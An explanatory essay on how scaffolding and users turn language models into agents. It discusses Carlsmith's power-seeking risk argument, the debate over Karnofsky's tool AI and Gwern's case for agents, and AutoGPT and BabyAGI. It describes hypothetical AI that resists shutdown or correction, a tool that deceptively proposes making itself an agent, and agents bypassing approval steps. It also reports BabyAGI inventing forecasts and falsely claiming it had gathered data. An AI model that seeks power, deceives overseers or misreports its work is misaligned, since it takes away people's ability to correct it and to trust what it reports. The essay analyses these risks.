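# How Scaffolding and Human Users Turn Tool-Like AI Models into Agents

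## Tools, agents and scaffolds, and what the risk argument assumes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these networks on very large collections of writing, then offer them through chat programs and through an interface that other software can call. In its simplest use, a model works like a reference tool, where a person asks a question, reads the answer and decides what to do about it. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, acts on its surroundings and adjusts when something gets in the way. Programmers now routinely turn language models into agents by writing software that calls a model repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in its output, and feeds the results back in as new text.

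According to one influential older argument about the dangers of AI, highly capable systems could escape human control because they would pursue goals, and power helps with almost any goal. A common objection is that a language model has no goals because it only answers prompts. The usual reply is that people will turn such models into agents anyway, by adding software or simply by working alongside them. How well this reply works depends on what the software and people add, and on what kind of goal the original argument requires.

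### What a bare model does

"Model" here means only the trained network. Software splits the input into tokens, which are short fragments of text, and the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the output is complete. The model does no computation between calls, and a call doesn't change its weights, the numbers that training produced.

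Chat programs hide this, because they seem to remember what the user typed a minute ago. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the programmer's software sends the whole conversation again with every request. Anthropic is testing an exception in which its servers hold the conversation and the software sends only the new messages, but such a thread expires five minutes after the last request. Even then, the memory is stored text and the model itself has not changed. The guide also says that the earlier replies need not have come from Claude, so a programmer can write both sides of an exchange that never took place and the model will continue it. The record of what a system has been doing, and for what purpose, therefore lies outside the model, where whoever controls the record can edit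 it.

### What a scaffold adds

The scaffold, which many papers call a "harness", is the software around the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses "harness" for the program that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the tools, memory and other modules that programmers attach to it. Here, "scaffold" covers both.

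Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, defined the thing exactly, as three procedures. Call them *C*, *U* and *T*, and let *s* stand for the state: the history so far, any files and plans, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. As long as *T*(*s*ₜ) = 0, the scaffold repeats the following (in slightly simplified notation):

*c*ₜ = *C*(*s*ₜ),  *a*ₜ ~ *π*(· | *c*ₜ),  (*o*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) ~ *U*(· | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

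*C* builds the context *c*, which is the text the model receives. This text contains instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and some or all of the history. Given the context, the model *π* produces a probability distribution over responses, and the action *a* is a draw from that distribution. *U* carries out the action, collects the result *o* and updates the state. *T* checks the state and ends the run when some condition holds. The model is one of the three terms in the display. Everything kept from one round to the next is stored in *s*, and the model receives only what *C* selects from it.

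For example, suppose a person types, "If it's going to rain on Saturday, email my sister and move the picnic to Sunday." The scaffold has two tools, one that fetches forecasts and one that sends email. *C* combines the standing instructions, the descriptions of the two tools and the person's message, and sends them to the model. The model outputs a structured request for Saturday's forecast. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own", so *U* runs the request, gets back "heavy rain from noon" and adds that to the history. *T* lets the run continue because the last output was a tool request.

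In the second round, *C* resends everything from the first round plus the forecast. The output is a request to send an email, with the text drafted. A scaffold designed to be cautious stops here and asks the person for approval; otherwise *U* sends the email and records that it was sent. In the third round, the output is an ordinary sentence telling the person that the sister has the news. Because it contains no tool request, *T* ends the run.

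This cycle is the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, where there can be hundreds of tool calls between a person's message and the final reply. In both companies' designs, the loop continues as long as the model's output requests tools, so the model has a large influence on when the work ends. A programmer could instead write *T* so that each "finished" message triggers a new prompt, and the system would continue until the budget ran out or somebody closed the program.

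Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. Because the scaffold re-sends the conversation with each call, a long run will eventually fill the window. Codex deals with this by compaction. Once the conversation passes a certain length, Bolin explains, the software replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. The model no longer receives anything the shorter list leaves out. If the person with the picnic had added "but check with me before sending anything", and compaction dropped those words, the system would keep working toward the goal without that condition.

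A composite system is a model together with its scaffold, its users, or both. The definition includes users because a person can do by hand what *C*, *U* and *T* do in software. For example, someone might ask a chat program whether to move a picnic, look up the forecast and paste it in, copy the suggested email into a mail program, and return the next day with the sister's answer. The person and the model then form a human-AI composite, which runs an agent loop with the human in place of the scaffold.

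*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a system that perceives an environment, keeps track of state, reasons and decides, acts, and adapts to feedback in pursuit of a task objective. Under this definition, neither a single model call nor a fixed script that runs the same way whatever happens is an agent. The survey also treats the goal as part of a particular run, not as an internal component of the agent, which will matter when the argument turns to whose goals a system has.

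Reid and colleagues call scaffolding necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent. They credit much of the recent progress to training inside the AI companies, particularly reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. This kind of training rewards outputs that succeed, which makes similar outputs more likely. Anthropic likewise reports that it optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs that used the exact formats of its standard tools. Developers have trained the models in today's agents to work in the agent loop, so some of the ability to steer toward a result is in the weights before anyone adds a scaffold.

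### The risk argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report from Open Philanthropy, states the risk argument precisely enough to dispute. The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using models of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

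Together these properties give a system reasons to seek power. An instrumental goal is worth pursuing because it helps with many other goals. Carlsmith takes a list of them from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: staying in existence, keeping one's objectives unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. A planner that understands its situation can see that each of these would serve its objective, whatever that is. Being switched off or corrected would usually get in the way, so the same reasoning would lead it to resist correction, even without malice.

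The danger then comes from misalignment, a system's pursuit of outcomes that its developers and users did not want. Carlsmith distinguishes this from error. An AI that loses money on the stock market because it misjudged a share price was trying to do the right thing, whereas a misaligned system competently pursues the wrong end. He also distinguishes misalignment from power-seeking. A system that is supposed to supply electricity to two towns might, because of a flaw in its objectives, supply only one of them during certain storms. People may suffer, but engineers can notice the fault and fix it. If the system hacks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists when the engineers try to remove it, it is seeking power and working against the correction.

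From there, Carlsmith's argument has six steps: (1) by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power, with very damaging results; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity as a whole has permanently lost power; and (6) that outcome would be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He put the probability that all six hold at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later, and called the figure highly unstable.

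The agency premise is the claim that advanced AI systems will plan toward goals of their own. In Carlsmith's version, it is in the first two steps, which suppose that people will be able to build agentic planners and will want to. All the later steps depend on it, because power is useful only to a system that has an objective. A system without one can still be dangerous, but in the same way as an ordinary machine.

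### The objection, and the reply

The objection is to that premise. According to the objection, a language model maps one text to another. Nothing happens inside it between calls, so it cannot be waiting for an opportunity. It may write a plan for robbing a bank, but only as a continuation of text that somebody supplied. Afterwards it does not carry out the plan, and it loses nothing if nobody else does. On this view, it therefore has no reason to want more computers or to mind being turned off. Carlsmith accepts much of this. Under his definition, a system that merely generates plans, for example by completing the words "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan:", is not an agentic planner, because it does not produce the plan in order to bring anything about.

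He does not accept the whole objection. A system that can only answer questions still qualifies if it plans while answering, and he thinks it possible that training a network hard enough on an unrelated-looking task, such as predicting text, would produce planning inside the network even if nobody intended it. Few people could rule this out by looking at the outputs. According to the reply about composite systems, which does not depend on this possibility, people will build agents out of the model even if it is not an agent by itself, because agents are more useful. The proposal to avoid building agents and keep AI as what Holden Karnofsky called "tool AI" dates from 2012. AutoGPT, a program that ran a language model in a loop, appeared in 2023.

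There is no longer any doubt that people will build agents, but it is harder to say whether those agents will satisfy the agency premise. Carlsmith's definitions make this easier, since he explicitly allows an agentic planner to consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans. His example is an automated chief executive. One system predicts how a plan would affect a company's earnings, another generates plans that score well with the first, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the chosen plan into tasks for others. None of the four is trying to raise earnings, yet together they plan how to raise them. People could take over some of the parts, which might serve as a check. But Carlsmith notes that if a person's contribution does not meaningfully constrain what the whole system does, it may make no difference whether a human or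 a machine supplies it. In a later essay, he says that his analysis also applies to an agent assembled from modules, taken as a whole.

Carlsmith himself identifies the argument's weak point, which is that people may slide between a loose and a strict notion of planning at different stages. The picnic system makes and executes a plan, so it would pass a loose test, but it does not follow that it would copy itself to another machine to make sure the sister hears about the rain. Carlsmith's later essay therefore sets stricter conditions. Planning must drive what the system does, and its behaviour must be coherent enough over time that it executes the plan it chose. The system must also rank its best option that involves seizing power above its best option that does not, all things considered, including the chance of failure and what it would have to do along the way. Carlsmith concedes that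 his earlier work left this part too vague, but he believes that existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions on agency and motivation.

### Five questions for any composite system

To decide how much of the agency premise a given system satisfies, one has to know where its agency comes from. Five questions bring that out:

1. Who sets the goal?
2. Where is the goal stored?
3. What keeps the system working on it?
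4. Does the system plan around obstacles, including attempts to stop it?
5. How far does the goal reach, in time and in the world?

In the picnic errand, the user sets the goal in a sentence of the conversation history, which the scaffold re-sends every round. Deleting that sentence removes the goal without changing the model. Things could therefore go wrong differently than if training had left an unwanted objective in the network. If compaction drops "check with me before sending anything", the system ends up pursuing something its user did not want, though nobody trained a bad objective into it. Carlsmith distinguishes bad objectives from mere mistakes, but the line is hard to draw in such a case, and he admits that he has no rigorous account of it. Some writers hold that goals supplied this way are enough for the risk argument, and others deny it.

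The third question is about persistence, or what keeps a system working toward the same goal over time. A scaffold can provide it by running the model in a loop, a person can provide it by returning every morning with another prompt, and a model can contribute by continuing to request tools when its first attempt fails. These sources of persistence differ considerably in how easy they are to interrupt.

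The fourth matters most for safety. If the forecast service is down and the next output requests a different weather site, the system has adjusted to an obstacle, which is what makes it useful. Getting around the approval step, or around a person who is trying to close the program, would use the same skill. Reid and colleagues use "planning" for outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them, without any claim about understanding or intent. Carlsmith similarly counts a system as planning if it comes close enough for predictions on that basis to hold up.

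A task that ends within days leaves little room for accumulating power. Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task with a ten-minute deadline, where breaking into other computers for extra processing power might help in principle, but there is no time to do it. He contrasts such tasks with instructions like "help this company grow over the next five years", under which money, influence and continued operation would all be useful.

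## The proposal to keep AI as a tool, and the case that users will want agents

The agency premise would fail if people chose not to build agents, and Holden Karnofsky proposed that they could make that choice and lose little. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), which he posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 11 May 2012, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky had already tried out the proposal in a 2011 conversation with Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's supporters.

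The institute expected that somebody would eventually build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It expected the AGI to maximise a utility function, a numerical score for how good each state of the world is, so it wanted to design a utility function acceptable to humans. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the designers did their best, because a small error could cause one and nobody could test the design before releasing it. He thought it would be safer to build a machine that didn't maximise a utility function.

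### Two programs that differ in one step

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program gains nothing when the driver obeys, so it has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky generalised the example into two instruction sets, which in shortened form are:

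Tool: (1) calculate which action *A* would maximise parameter *P*, given data set *D*; (2) summarise the calculation for the user.

Agent: (1) calculate which action *A* would maximise parameter *P*, given data set *D*; (2) execute *A*.

For the map, *D* would be the roads and current traffic, and *P* would be how short the trip is. The tool's summary includes *A*, the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and other actions that score well. Neither step instructs the tool to make *P* high in the world. A tool can still misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from it, and he considered it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something. *Tools versus agents*, a later post about his distinction, gives the example of an AI that is asked to "prevent human suffering" and comes up with two plans, killing all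 humans and curing all diseases. If the AI is a tool, a person can read both plans and reject the first, whereas an agent would carry out whichever scores higher.

In a system built on a language model, the scaffold determines which version of step 2 the system uses. In the picnic errand, the model outputs a request to send an email. The system is a tool if the software prints that request on the screen and an agent if the software runs it, though the network is the same in both cases. Karnofsky offered the ability to separate out the execute step as a safety feature, and it is one, since a programmer can always leave that step out. But anyone who has the tool can also add the step with a little code.

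Step 1 fits language models less well. Karnofsky expected a program that would list possible actions and their scores so that people could examine its reasoning. With a language model, any comparison of options happens mostly inside the network, where the user can't inspect it. Someone using a chat program can therefore still reject its suggestions, but sees much less of the reasoning behind them than Karnofsky expected.

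Karnofsky anticipated several objections. Some people held that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, which would inevitably produce an agent. He replied that a tool could stop after a set number of rounds of self-improvement and still be a tool. Others pointed out that collecting data is itself an action. Under his definition, a tool takes its data, *D*, as fixed, perhaps with a small set of safe ways to gather more, and otherwise recommends what to collect and why. Programmers could then remove human review step by step, wherever experience showed that the process worked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had argued earlier that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague and replied that modern software seems to work without goals.

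Another objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky did not deny this, but he answered that anyone reckless enough to do it would be unlikely to slow down to apply the institute's theory of safe goals. He argued that the right response would therefore be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

### The person as bottleneck

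The most thorough reply to Karnofsky is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. The "want" in the title refers to pressure from the people who use AI and compete with one another. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools because they get more done and end up more intelligent.

The economic half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a machine takes nine minutes over a task and a person then takes one minute to check the result, for a total of ten minutes. Engineers make the machine 100 times faster, which cuts its part to 0.09 minutes, or about five seconds. The task now takes 1.09 minutes. A 100-fold improvement in the machine has produced only a 9-fold gain overall (10 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 9.2), and the person now takes up 92% of the time. In general, if the machine's part was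 a fraction *p* of the original time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

With *p* = 0.9, *S* stays below 10 however large *k* becomes.

In the same example, dropping the human check would have saved one minute in ten before the improvement, but afterwards it makes the task another twelve times faster. The incentive to drop it grows as the machine improves, and Gwern expects that firms will at some point accept an AI that is worse in other respects if it lets them leave the person out. If the person instead reviews ten tasks together in one minute, the human share falls to 0.1 minutes per task and the overall speedup rises to about 53-fold. A firm can therefore recover much of the lost speed by having someone look less often, without ever deciding outright to remove human control.

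Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of decisions, and a rival without an overseer wins. Gwern also points to American military drones, which the Air Force had trouble hiring and keeping enough pilots to oversee. There were signs that operational pressure was pushing those pilots to approve decisions automatically. The Pentagon had long insisted that a human would always make the decision, but by 2019, according to Gwern, its papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

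Speed would matter less if human checks reliably caught mistakes, but Gwern doubts that they do for long. People who rarely have to intervene lose the skill to do so, like drivers who follow their navigation system blindly. In advanced chess, where a human and a program play as a team, the human's interventions eventually did more harm than good. People also approve requests out of habit. Oversight may still help in other cases, but these examples show that its value depends on whether the overseer could have found the better answer.

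Gwern also disputes Karnofsky's starting example, Google Maps. The software only displays routes, but countless drivers follow them, their driving changes the traffic, and data about the new traffic goes back into the software. Gwern assumes that Google also runs constant experiments on users to increase usage. Viewed as a whole, the software, the company and the drivers form a system that adjusts to results as it pursues a measurable goal that no driver asked for. Gwern calls this system a "secret agent" with a hidden reward function. YouTube is a clearer case because the company deliberately replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said that it could "lead the users toward a different state".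 In both cases, the software still only displays suggestions, and people carry them out.

### Actions that improve learning

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, not just faster to use, because a system that can choose actions learns more from the same effort. Actions here include choices about computation, training and design as well as acts in the outside world. A network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on (called attention) and how long to keep computing. A training program can choose which examples to learn from next, and another program can choose the network's structure. A system with access to the world can run experiments.

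Choosing each test after seeing the last result can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. A machine that has to find a material's melting point between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree, needs about 1,000 tests if somebody fixes all the temperatures in advance. If it can choose each temperature itself, it can start at 500, move to 250 or 750 depending on whether the material melted, and keep halving the range until it finishes after ten tests. Gwern cites the general result that, on simple problems of this kind, choosing examples this way reduces the number required for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

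Passive data also has predictable gaps. A program that learns Go only from records of expert games gets no examples of the positions that follow absurd moves, because experts don't play them, so it can play badly against an opponent who does. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players, first learned to predict human moves and reached professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which produced positions that appear in no human game.

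Gwern offers a general argument too, and calls it a "trivial proof". An agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can simply refrain from every action except communicating. The possible behaviours *T* of a tool are thus a subset of the possible behaviours *G* of an agent, and for any measure of performance *V*,

max over *G* of *V* ≥ max over *T* of *V*.

The agent does as well as the tool where actions don't help, and better where they do. Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon for exploration to be worthwhile. Both assumptions can fail. A system that makes only a few decisions, all irreversible, never gets enough data, and exploring is a poor idea when each mistake injures someone. Gwern also allows that someone could accept that agents perform at least as well as tools and still believe the two are equally intelligent.

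The larger problem is the overly broad definition of agency in this half of the argument. Nearly all current large language models use attention, yet a bare model still only turns text into text. Choosing training examples doesn't give a system plans about the world either. Of the actions Gwern lists, only those that reach outside the computer come close to the kind of agency the premise describes, and Karnofsky wanted to route those through people.

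The evidence for Gwern's argument from language models since then is mixed. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, acquired its general abilities by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing any of the text or running experiments. The computer scientist Boaz Barak still thinks most of the intelligence of today's systems comes from a non-agentic model of this kind. But much of the more recent progress appears to come from the reinforcement learning that AI companies have added since. Gwern seems to have been right about these later gains but to have underestimated how far prediction alone could go before them.

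GPT-3 also blurred the line between tool and agent. It learned to predict text written by people with goals, so it learned to continue text as such people would. Gwern had thought the possibility of a tool developing its own planning was mostly theoretical, until GPT-3 imitated agents so well after being trained only on prediction.

### When the best plan is to unleash the planner

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, reached a similar conclusion without mentioning markets or learning. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines a tool asked to find the best plan for some goal, given the energy, money and influence its controller has. Good plans use resources well, and one of the controller's resources is the AI itself, which is clever and may be able to improve itself. So for almost any goal, the best plan would be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the smarter the AI,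 the better this plan becomes.

The plan need not say so openly. It might be a complicated scheme that has this result as a side effect, or one that copies the software into an agent. It might also have people consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which requires no change to the code. The person then supplies the actions and the persistence, forming a human-AI composite in which the human no longer makes any decisions.

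One commenter objected that a tool able to make a plan for turning itself into an agent "already is an agent by definition". The reply was that the tool might only be ranking plans by quality, with "use this piece of software as an agent" at the top. The reply is right under Karnofsky's definitions, since ranking a plan is step 1, which tools and agents both do. Other commenters said that the plan would appear only if somebody gave the tool an open-ended goal, and that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells. The answer was that people narrowed the search for Google Maps by hand, and that narrowing it safely for a general planner is the hard part.

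A further exchange in the comments considers a tool that ranks plans by their chance of success if people adopt them. Plan A is described as "Make me an agent, gimme resources", and somebody would object and stop it. Plan B is the same plan described as "How to give everyone a hug and a pony", and nobody would object until it was too late. Plan B ranks higher, so the tool proposes it and deceives people without intending to. This can happen only if the ranking accounts for the plan's wording and people's reaction to it. Karnofsky's tool chooses the action in step 1 and describes it in step 2, and nothing in step 2 rewards a description for being persuasive. His safety claim therefore depends on keeping the two steps separate. Training that rewards answers people approve of combines the steps, and language models trained on human ratings are trained this way.

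Armstrong's argument remains a thought experiment. It assumes a planner that searches through all possible plans, including its own conversion into an agent, and ranks them correctly. According to the comments, the argument certainly works in a toy setup, but how far it carries over to the real world is an open question.

### How the forecast turned out

Karnofsky claimed that a tool-AGI was possible and that it "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Later language models support the first claim. GPT-3 and its successors were far more general than Google Maps but only answered prompts, which is much closer to his picture than to a machine maximising a utility function.

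The second did not hold up for long. Programmers began turning models into agents without needing to be persuaded, by the AI itself or by anyone else. By one later recollection, it took a few weeks in June 2020 for somebody to connect GPT-3 to a command line, a text interface for controlling a computer, and try to make it run autonomously. Not long afterwards, companies began giving models access to the live internet, and start-ups such as Adept formed solely to turn them into agents. OpenAI gave ChatGPT plug-ins and a virtual computer on which it could run code. Coding agents such as Codex came later.

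In 2023, eleven years after the essay, participants in the discussion thread *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* debated which side had been right. One gave Karnofsky credit for foreseeing something like the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning in the end, because people were making these systems agentic as fast as they could. In the same discussion on another forum, one commenter considered both sides fairly wrong, since single systems had become useful for many more things than the tool camp expected. Another said they would admit to having been very wrong if, after five years, the best systems were still basically autocomplete, could not take long series of actions without humans, and could not learn as they went. Three years on, systems can already take long series of actions without humans, which settles that part in Gwern's favour. As for learning,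 a model's weights still do not change from one call to the next.

Gwern names regulation, unusual situations, fear of very bad outcomes and correlated failures as things that may slow or stop the adoption of agents, and he never predicted that agents would replace tools everywhere. Amdahl's law leaves these factors out because it counts only time, but a rough calculation can include them. Suppose that each check costs one dollar of a person's time, that one action in 1,000 is harmful, and that the person catches half of the harmful ones. Checking then prevents one harmful action for every 2,000 dollars spent, so it pays for itself only if the average harm exceeds 2,000 dollars. A wrong restaurant booking does far less harm than that, while a wrong dose of a dangerous drug may do far more. If the person becomes careless and catches only one harmful action in twenty, the threshold rises to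 20,000 dollars.

A firm that is liable for harm will keep the human check longer than one that can leave others to pay. Regulation can remove the choice, as it does where only a licensed person may prescribe a medicine. Correlated failures increase the potential harm, since a flaw in a program is present in every copy. Gwern gives the example of an attacker who hacks a whole fleet of drones.

In some work, letting the AI act also saves little time. One of Gwern's examples of a tool is an AI that predicts which chemical compounds would make useful drugs. The medical trials that follow take years whatever the AI does, so by Amdahl's law there is little to gain from making it an agent. The engineer Eric Drexler expects such cases to be common. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* describes the future he expects, full of superhuman services such as a translation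 program that outdoes every human translator but has no wish even to become better at translating. Such services may well flourish, but people could still build agents alongside them.

### What the demand for agents implies about danger

Gwern's economic argument supports only the first two steps of Carlsmith's argument, and only in a loose sense of "agent". A program that books flights without asking fully fits Gwern's forecast but, like the picnic system, may fall well short of Carlsmith's stricter conditions for seeking power.

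One participant in the 2023 thread argued that the evidence on this point was reassuring. Writers on AI risk had often used the example of a machine told to fill a cauldron. Because its score rewards certainty that the cauldron is full, it floods the room and fights off anyone who tries to stop it. The commenter expected that a language model in a robot's body would just fill the cauldron, and stop if asked. Another replied that none of this matters if someone trains a system that plans extremely well and desperately wants one simple thing. The demand that Gwern describes is mostly for machines that do a task and stop when asked, though it includes some open-ended goals. According to Gwern, people want "a money pump spitting cash at us" rather than good advice about shares. An agent with that goal could always use more money and more time, and its owner would have a reason not to interrupt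 it.

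## AutoGPT and ChaosGPT

A prototype of the "money pump" that Gwern expected people to want appeared on 30 March 2023, sixteen days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a gaming and software company, published AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. An early configuration was a character named Entrepreneur-GPT, whose first goal was "Increase net worth".

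AutoGPT collected 44,000 stars in seven days on the code-sharing site GitHub, where programmers use stars to bookmark projects they like, according to *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023). It soon ranked first on the site. It attracted people because anyone with an OpenAI account could now have what thezvi, in *On AutoGPT*, called "a prototype version of a self-directed agent".

### One round of the loop

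To start AutoGPT, the user typed a name, a role and some goals. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), posted by one user, reproduces the text that the program then sent to the model. The character in it was Entrepreneur-GPT, whose role was to develop and run businesses and whose goals included growing a Twitter account and managing several businesses autonomously. In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, another user's forum post, the character was Story-GPT and the only goal was to write a short story about flowers.

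The text around the goals was the same in both cases. It instructed the model to make its decisions "without seeking user assistance" and to prefer simple strategies "with no legal complications". It then listed constraints, followed by commands that included searching the web, reading and writing files, running code and starting further GPT agents for subtasks. Finally, it required the model to reply in labelled fields that software could read.

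Xiao printed one such reply from VueGPT, a configuration for building websites with the Vue toolkit. VueGPT's task was to build a website for to-do lists.

| Field | Purpose | VueGPT's reply, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts | An idea for the next step | Look for a new version of Vue, then start on the website |
| Reasoning | Why this step | The newest stable version has the latest features and fixes |
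| Plan | A short list of steps | Check for updates; install any; otherwise build the website |
| Criticism | Faults in the above | None |
| Command | The action and its inputs | A Google search for the latest version |

Only the command had any effect outside the program. The software added the other fields to the history and sent them back to the model in the next round, so an earlier plan could influence the next step only as part of this text. Each reply contained a new plan, and nothing in the loop required the model to follow the old one. Chen, an investor at Sequoia, adds in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an account of the code, that AutoGPT could also call the model a second time to criticise a proposed action, prompting it to say whether the action was good or bad and why.

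The model received as much of the recent history as would fit, about 4,000 words according to the prompt. The software saved older material in a memory store, which by default was a file on the user's computer. It turned each piece of text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects, and added the stored pieces closest to the current situation to the prompt. Users could connect a specialised database for this, but Xiao thought that excessive, because a plain search through 10,000 pieces takes less than a second and a call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds. Similarity in subject is a crude test of usefulness. When the model was about to request a web page, for example, the search might not return an earlier note that the website had refused access.

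After each round the software printed the fields and waited for the user. *Auto-GPT*, the README file that Richards and his contributors published with the code, lists the user's options. Typing "y" authorised the command, "y -20" authorised the next twenty, and "n" closed the program. Anything else counted as feedback and became part of the next prompt. Although the prompt forbade the model to ask for help, the software paused for the user's permission each time. This pause gave the user all of their control, and a single option, "--continuous", removed it.

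The developers advised against this continuous mode, calling it "potentially dangerous" and warning that the AI might run forever or do things the user would never have approved. The user could still stop it by pressing Ctrl and C. In the discussion thread *Auto-GPT open-sourced disaster*, one reader quoted the warning and added, "Super safe and super good." *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by the role left to the user, and on its scale continuous mode turned the user from an approver into an observer. The mode did not make the model more capable, which fits the essay's view that designers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.

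### BabyAGI's task list

Two days before AutoGPT appeared, the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima described a similar program on Twitter, and he soon published a 140-line version called BabyAGI. The name came from people's reactions, and Nakajima said he did not mean to imply that the program was an AGI. In mid-April, *Fortune* covered it in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023).

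Whereas AutoGPT's plan was free text that the model rewrote every round, BabyAGI's was a list that the software kept. The company LangChain, which makes a framework for building such programs, published its own version of the code in LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*. The user supplies an objective, and the software repeats five steps:

1. It takes the first task off the list.
2. It sends the model the objective, the task and the names of up to five earlier tasks, and gets back a result.
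3. It stores the result.
4. It sends the model the objective, the result and the open tasks, and asks for new tasks.
5. It sends the model the objective and the whole list, and asks for a better order.

The software puts the objective in all three prompts and decides what comes next and when to stop, so no model call in this design has to keep track of the project. LangChain's version stops after a set number of rounds, or never if the user sets no limit.

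In LangChain's example, the objective is a weather report for San Francisco, with a limit of three rounds. The first task, "Make a todo list", produced five more tasks. After the program completed one of these, nine were left. The list is likely to grow under this design because each round removes one task and adds as many as the model generates, and the prompt in step 5 forbids removing any.

The results were also fictional. The program could not look up the weather, but its second result included a forecast of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit and a false statement that data had been gathered. The third gave a range of 60 to 70. The forecasts could easily disagree because step 2 passes along only the names of earlier tasks, so the prompt for the later forecast did not contain the first. LangChain acknowledges this, describing BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

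### Why most runs failed

The evidence about AutoGPT's performance is mostly anecdotal but consistent. Richards and his contributors warned that it might do badly in complex business situations, and asked anyone who found that it did well to share their results.

Repetition was the most common complaint. Xiao found several users whose copy had run all night and was still repeating itself. He blamed the short list of commands and GPT-4's limited ability to break a problem into steps that those commands could handle. The memory may have made the repetition worse, since a model that isn't given a record of its last attempt is likely to propose it again.

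Invented facts were another problem. When Chen told the program to plan a daughter's birthday party, its first command was to open a file named "daughter_preferences.txt", which did not exist. A reader who spots a wrong answer in a chat program can disregard it, but *What is AutoGPT?*, Belcic's explainer for IBM, notes that AutoGPT can make something up and then act on it in later tasks.

AutoGPT also recovered badly from ordinary setbacks. Chen reports that when it tried to open a tweet and Twitter returned an error meaning "not authorised", its next outputs showed no sign of understanding that logging in might help. He compared the agents of the time to new business graduates, who describe plausible solutions very well but carry them out very poorly.

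Running *Auto-GPT* cost money because OpenAI charged for every token in and out. Xiao assumed that each round filled GPT-4's window of 8,000 tokens, with 6,400 going in at 3 cents per thousand and 1,600 coming out at 6 cents per thousand. Each round would then cost 19.2 + 9.6 = 28.8 cents, and a small task of 50 rounds would cost $14.40. The program could not save a successful series of steps for reuse, so a user who paid this for a Christmas recipe would have to pay it again for a Thanksgiving recipe. At ten seconds per call, a program stuck in a loop for eight hours overnight would run 2,880 rounds and cost about $830. These are worst cases, because many rounds do not fill the window. The tutorial site ByteXD reported spending only $1.59 in a week of repeated use, while the developers of *Auto-GPT* estimated that a full day of work would cost up to $20.

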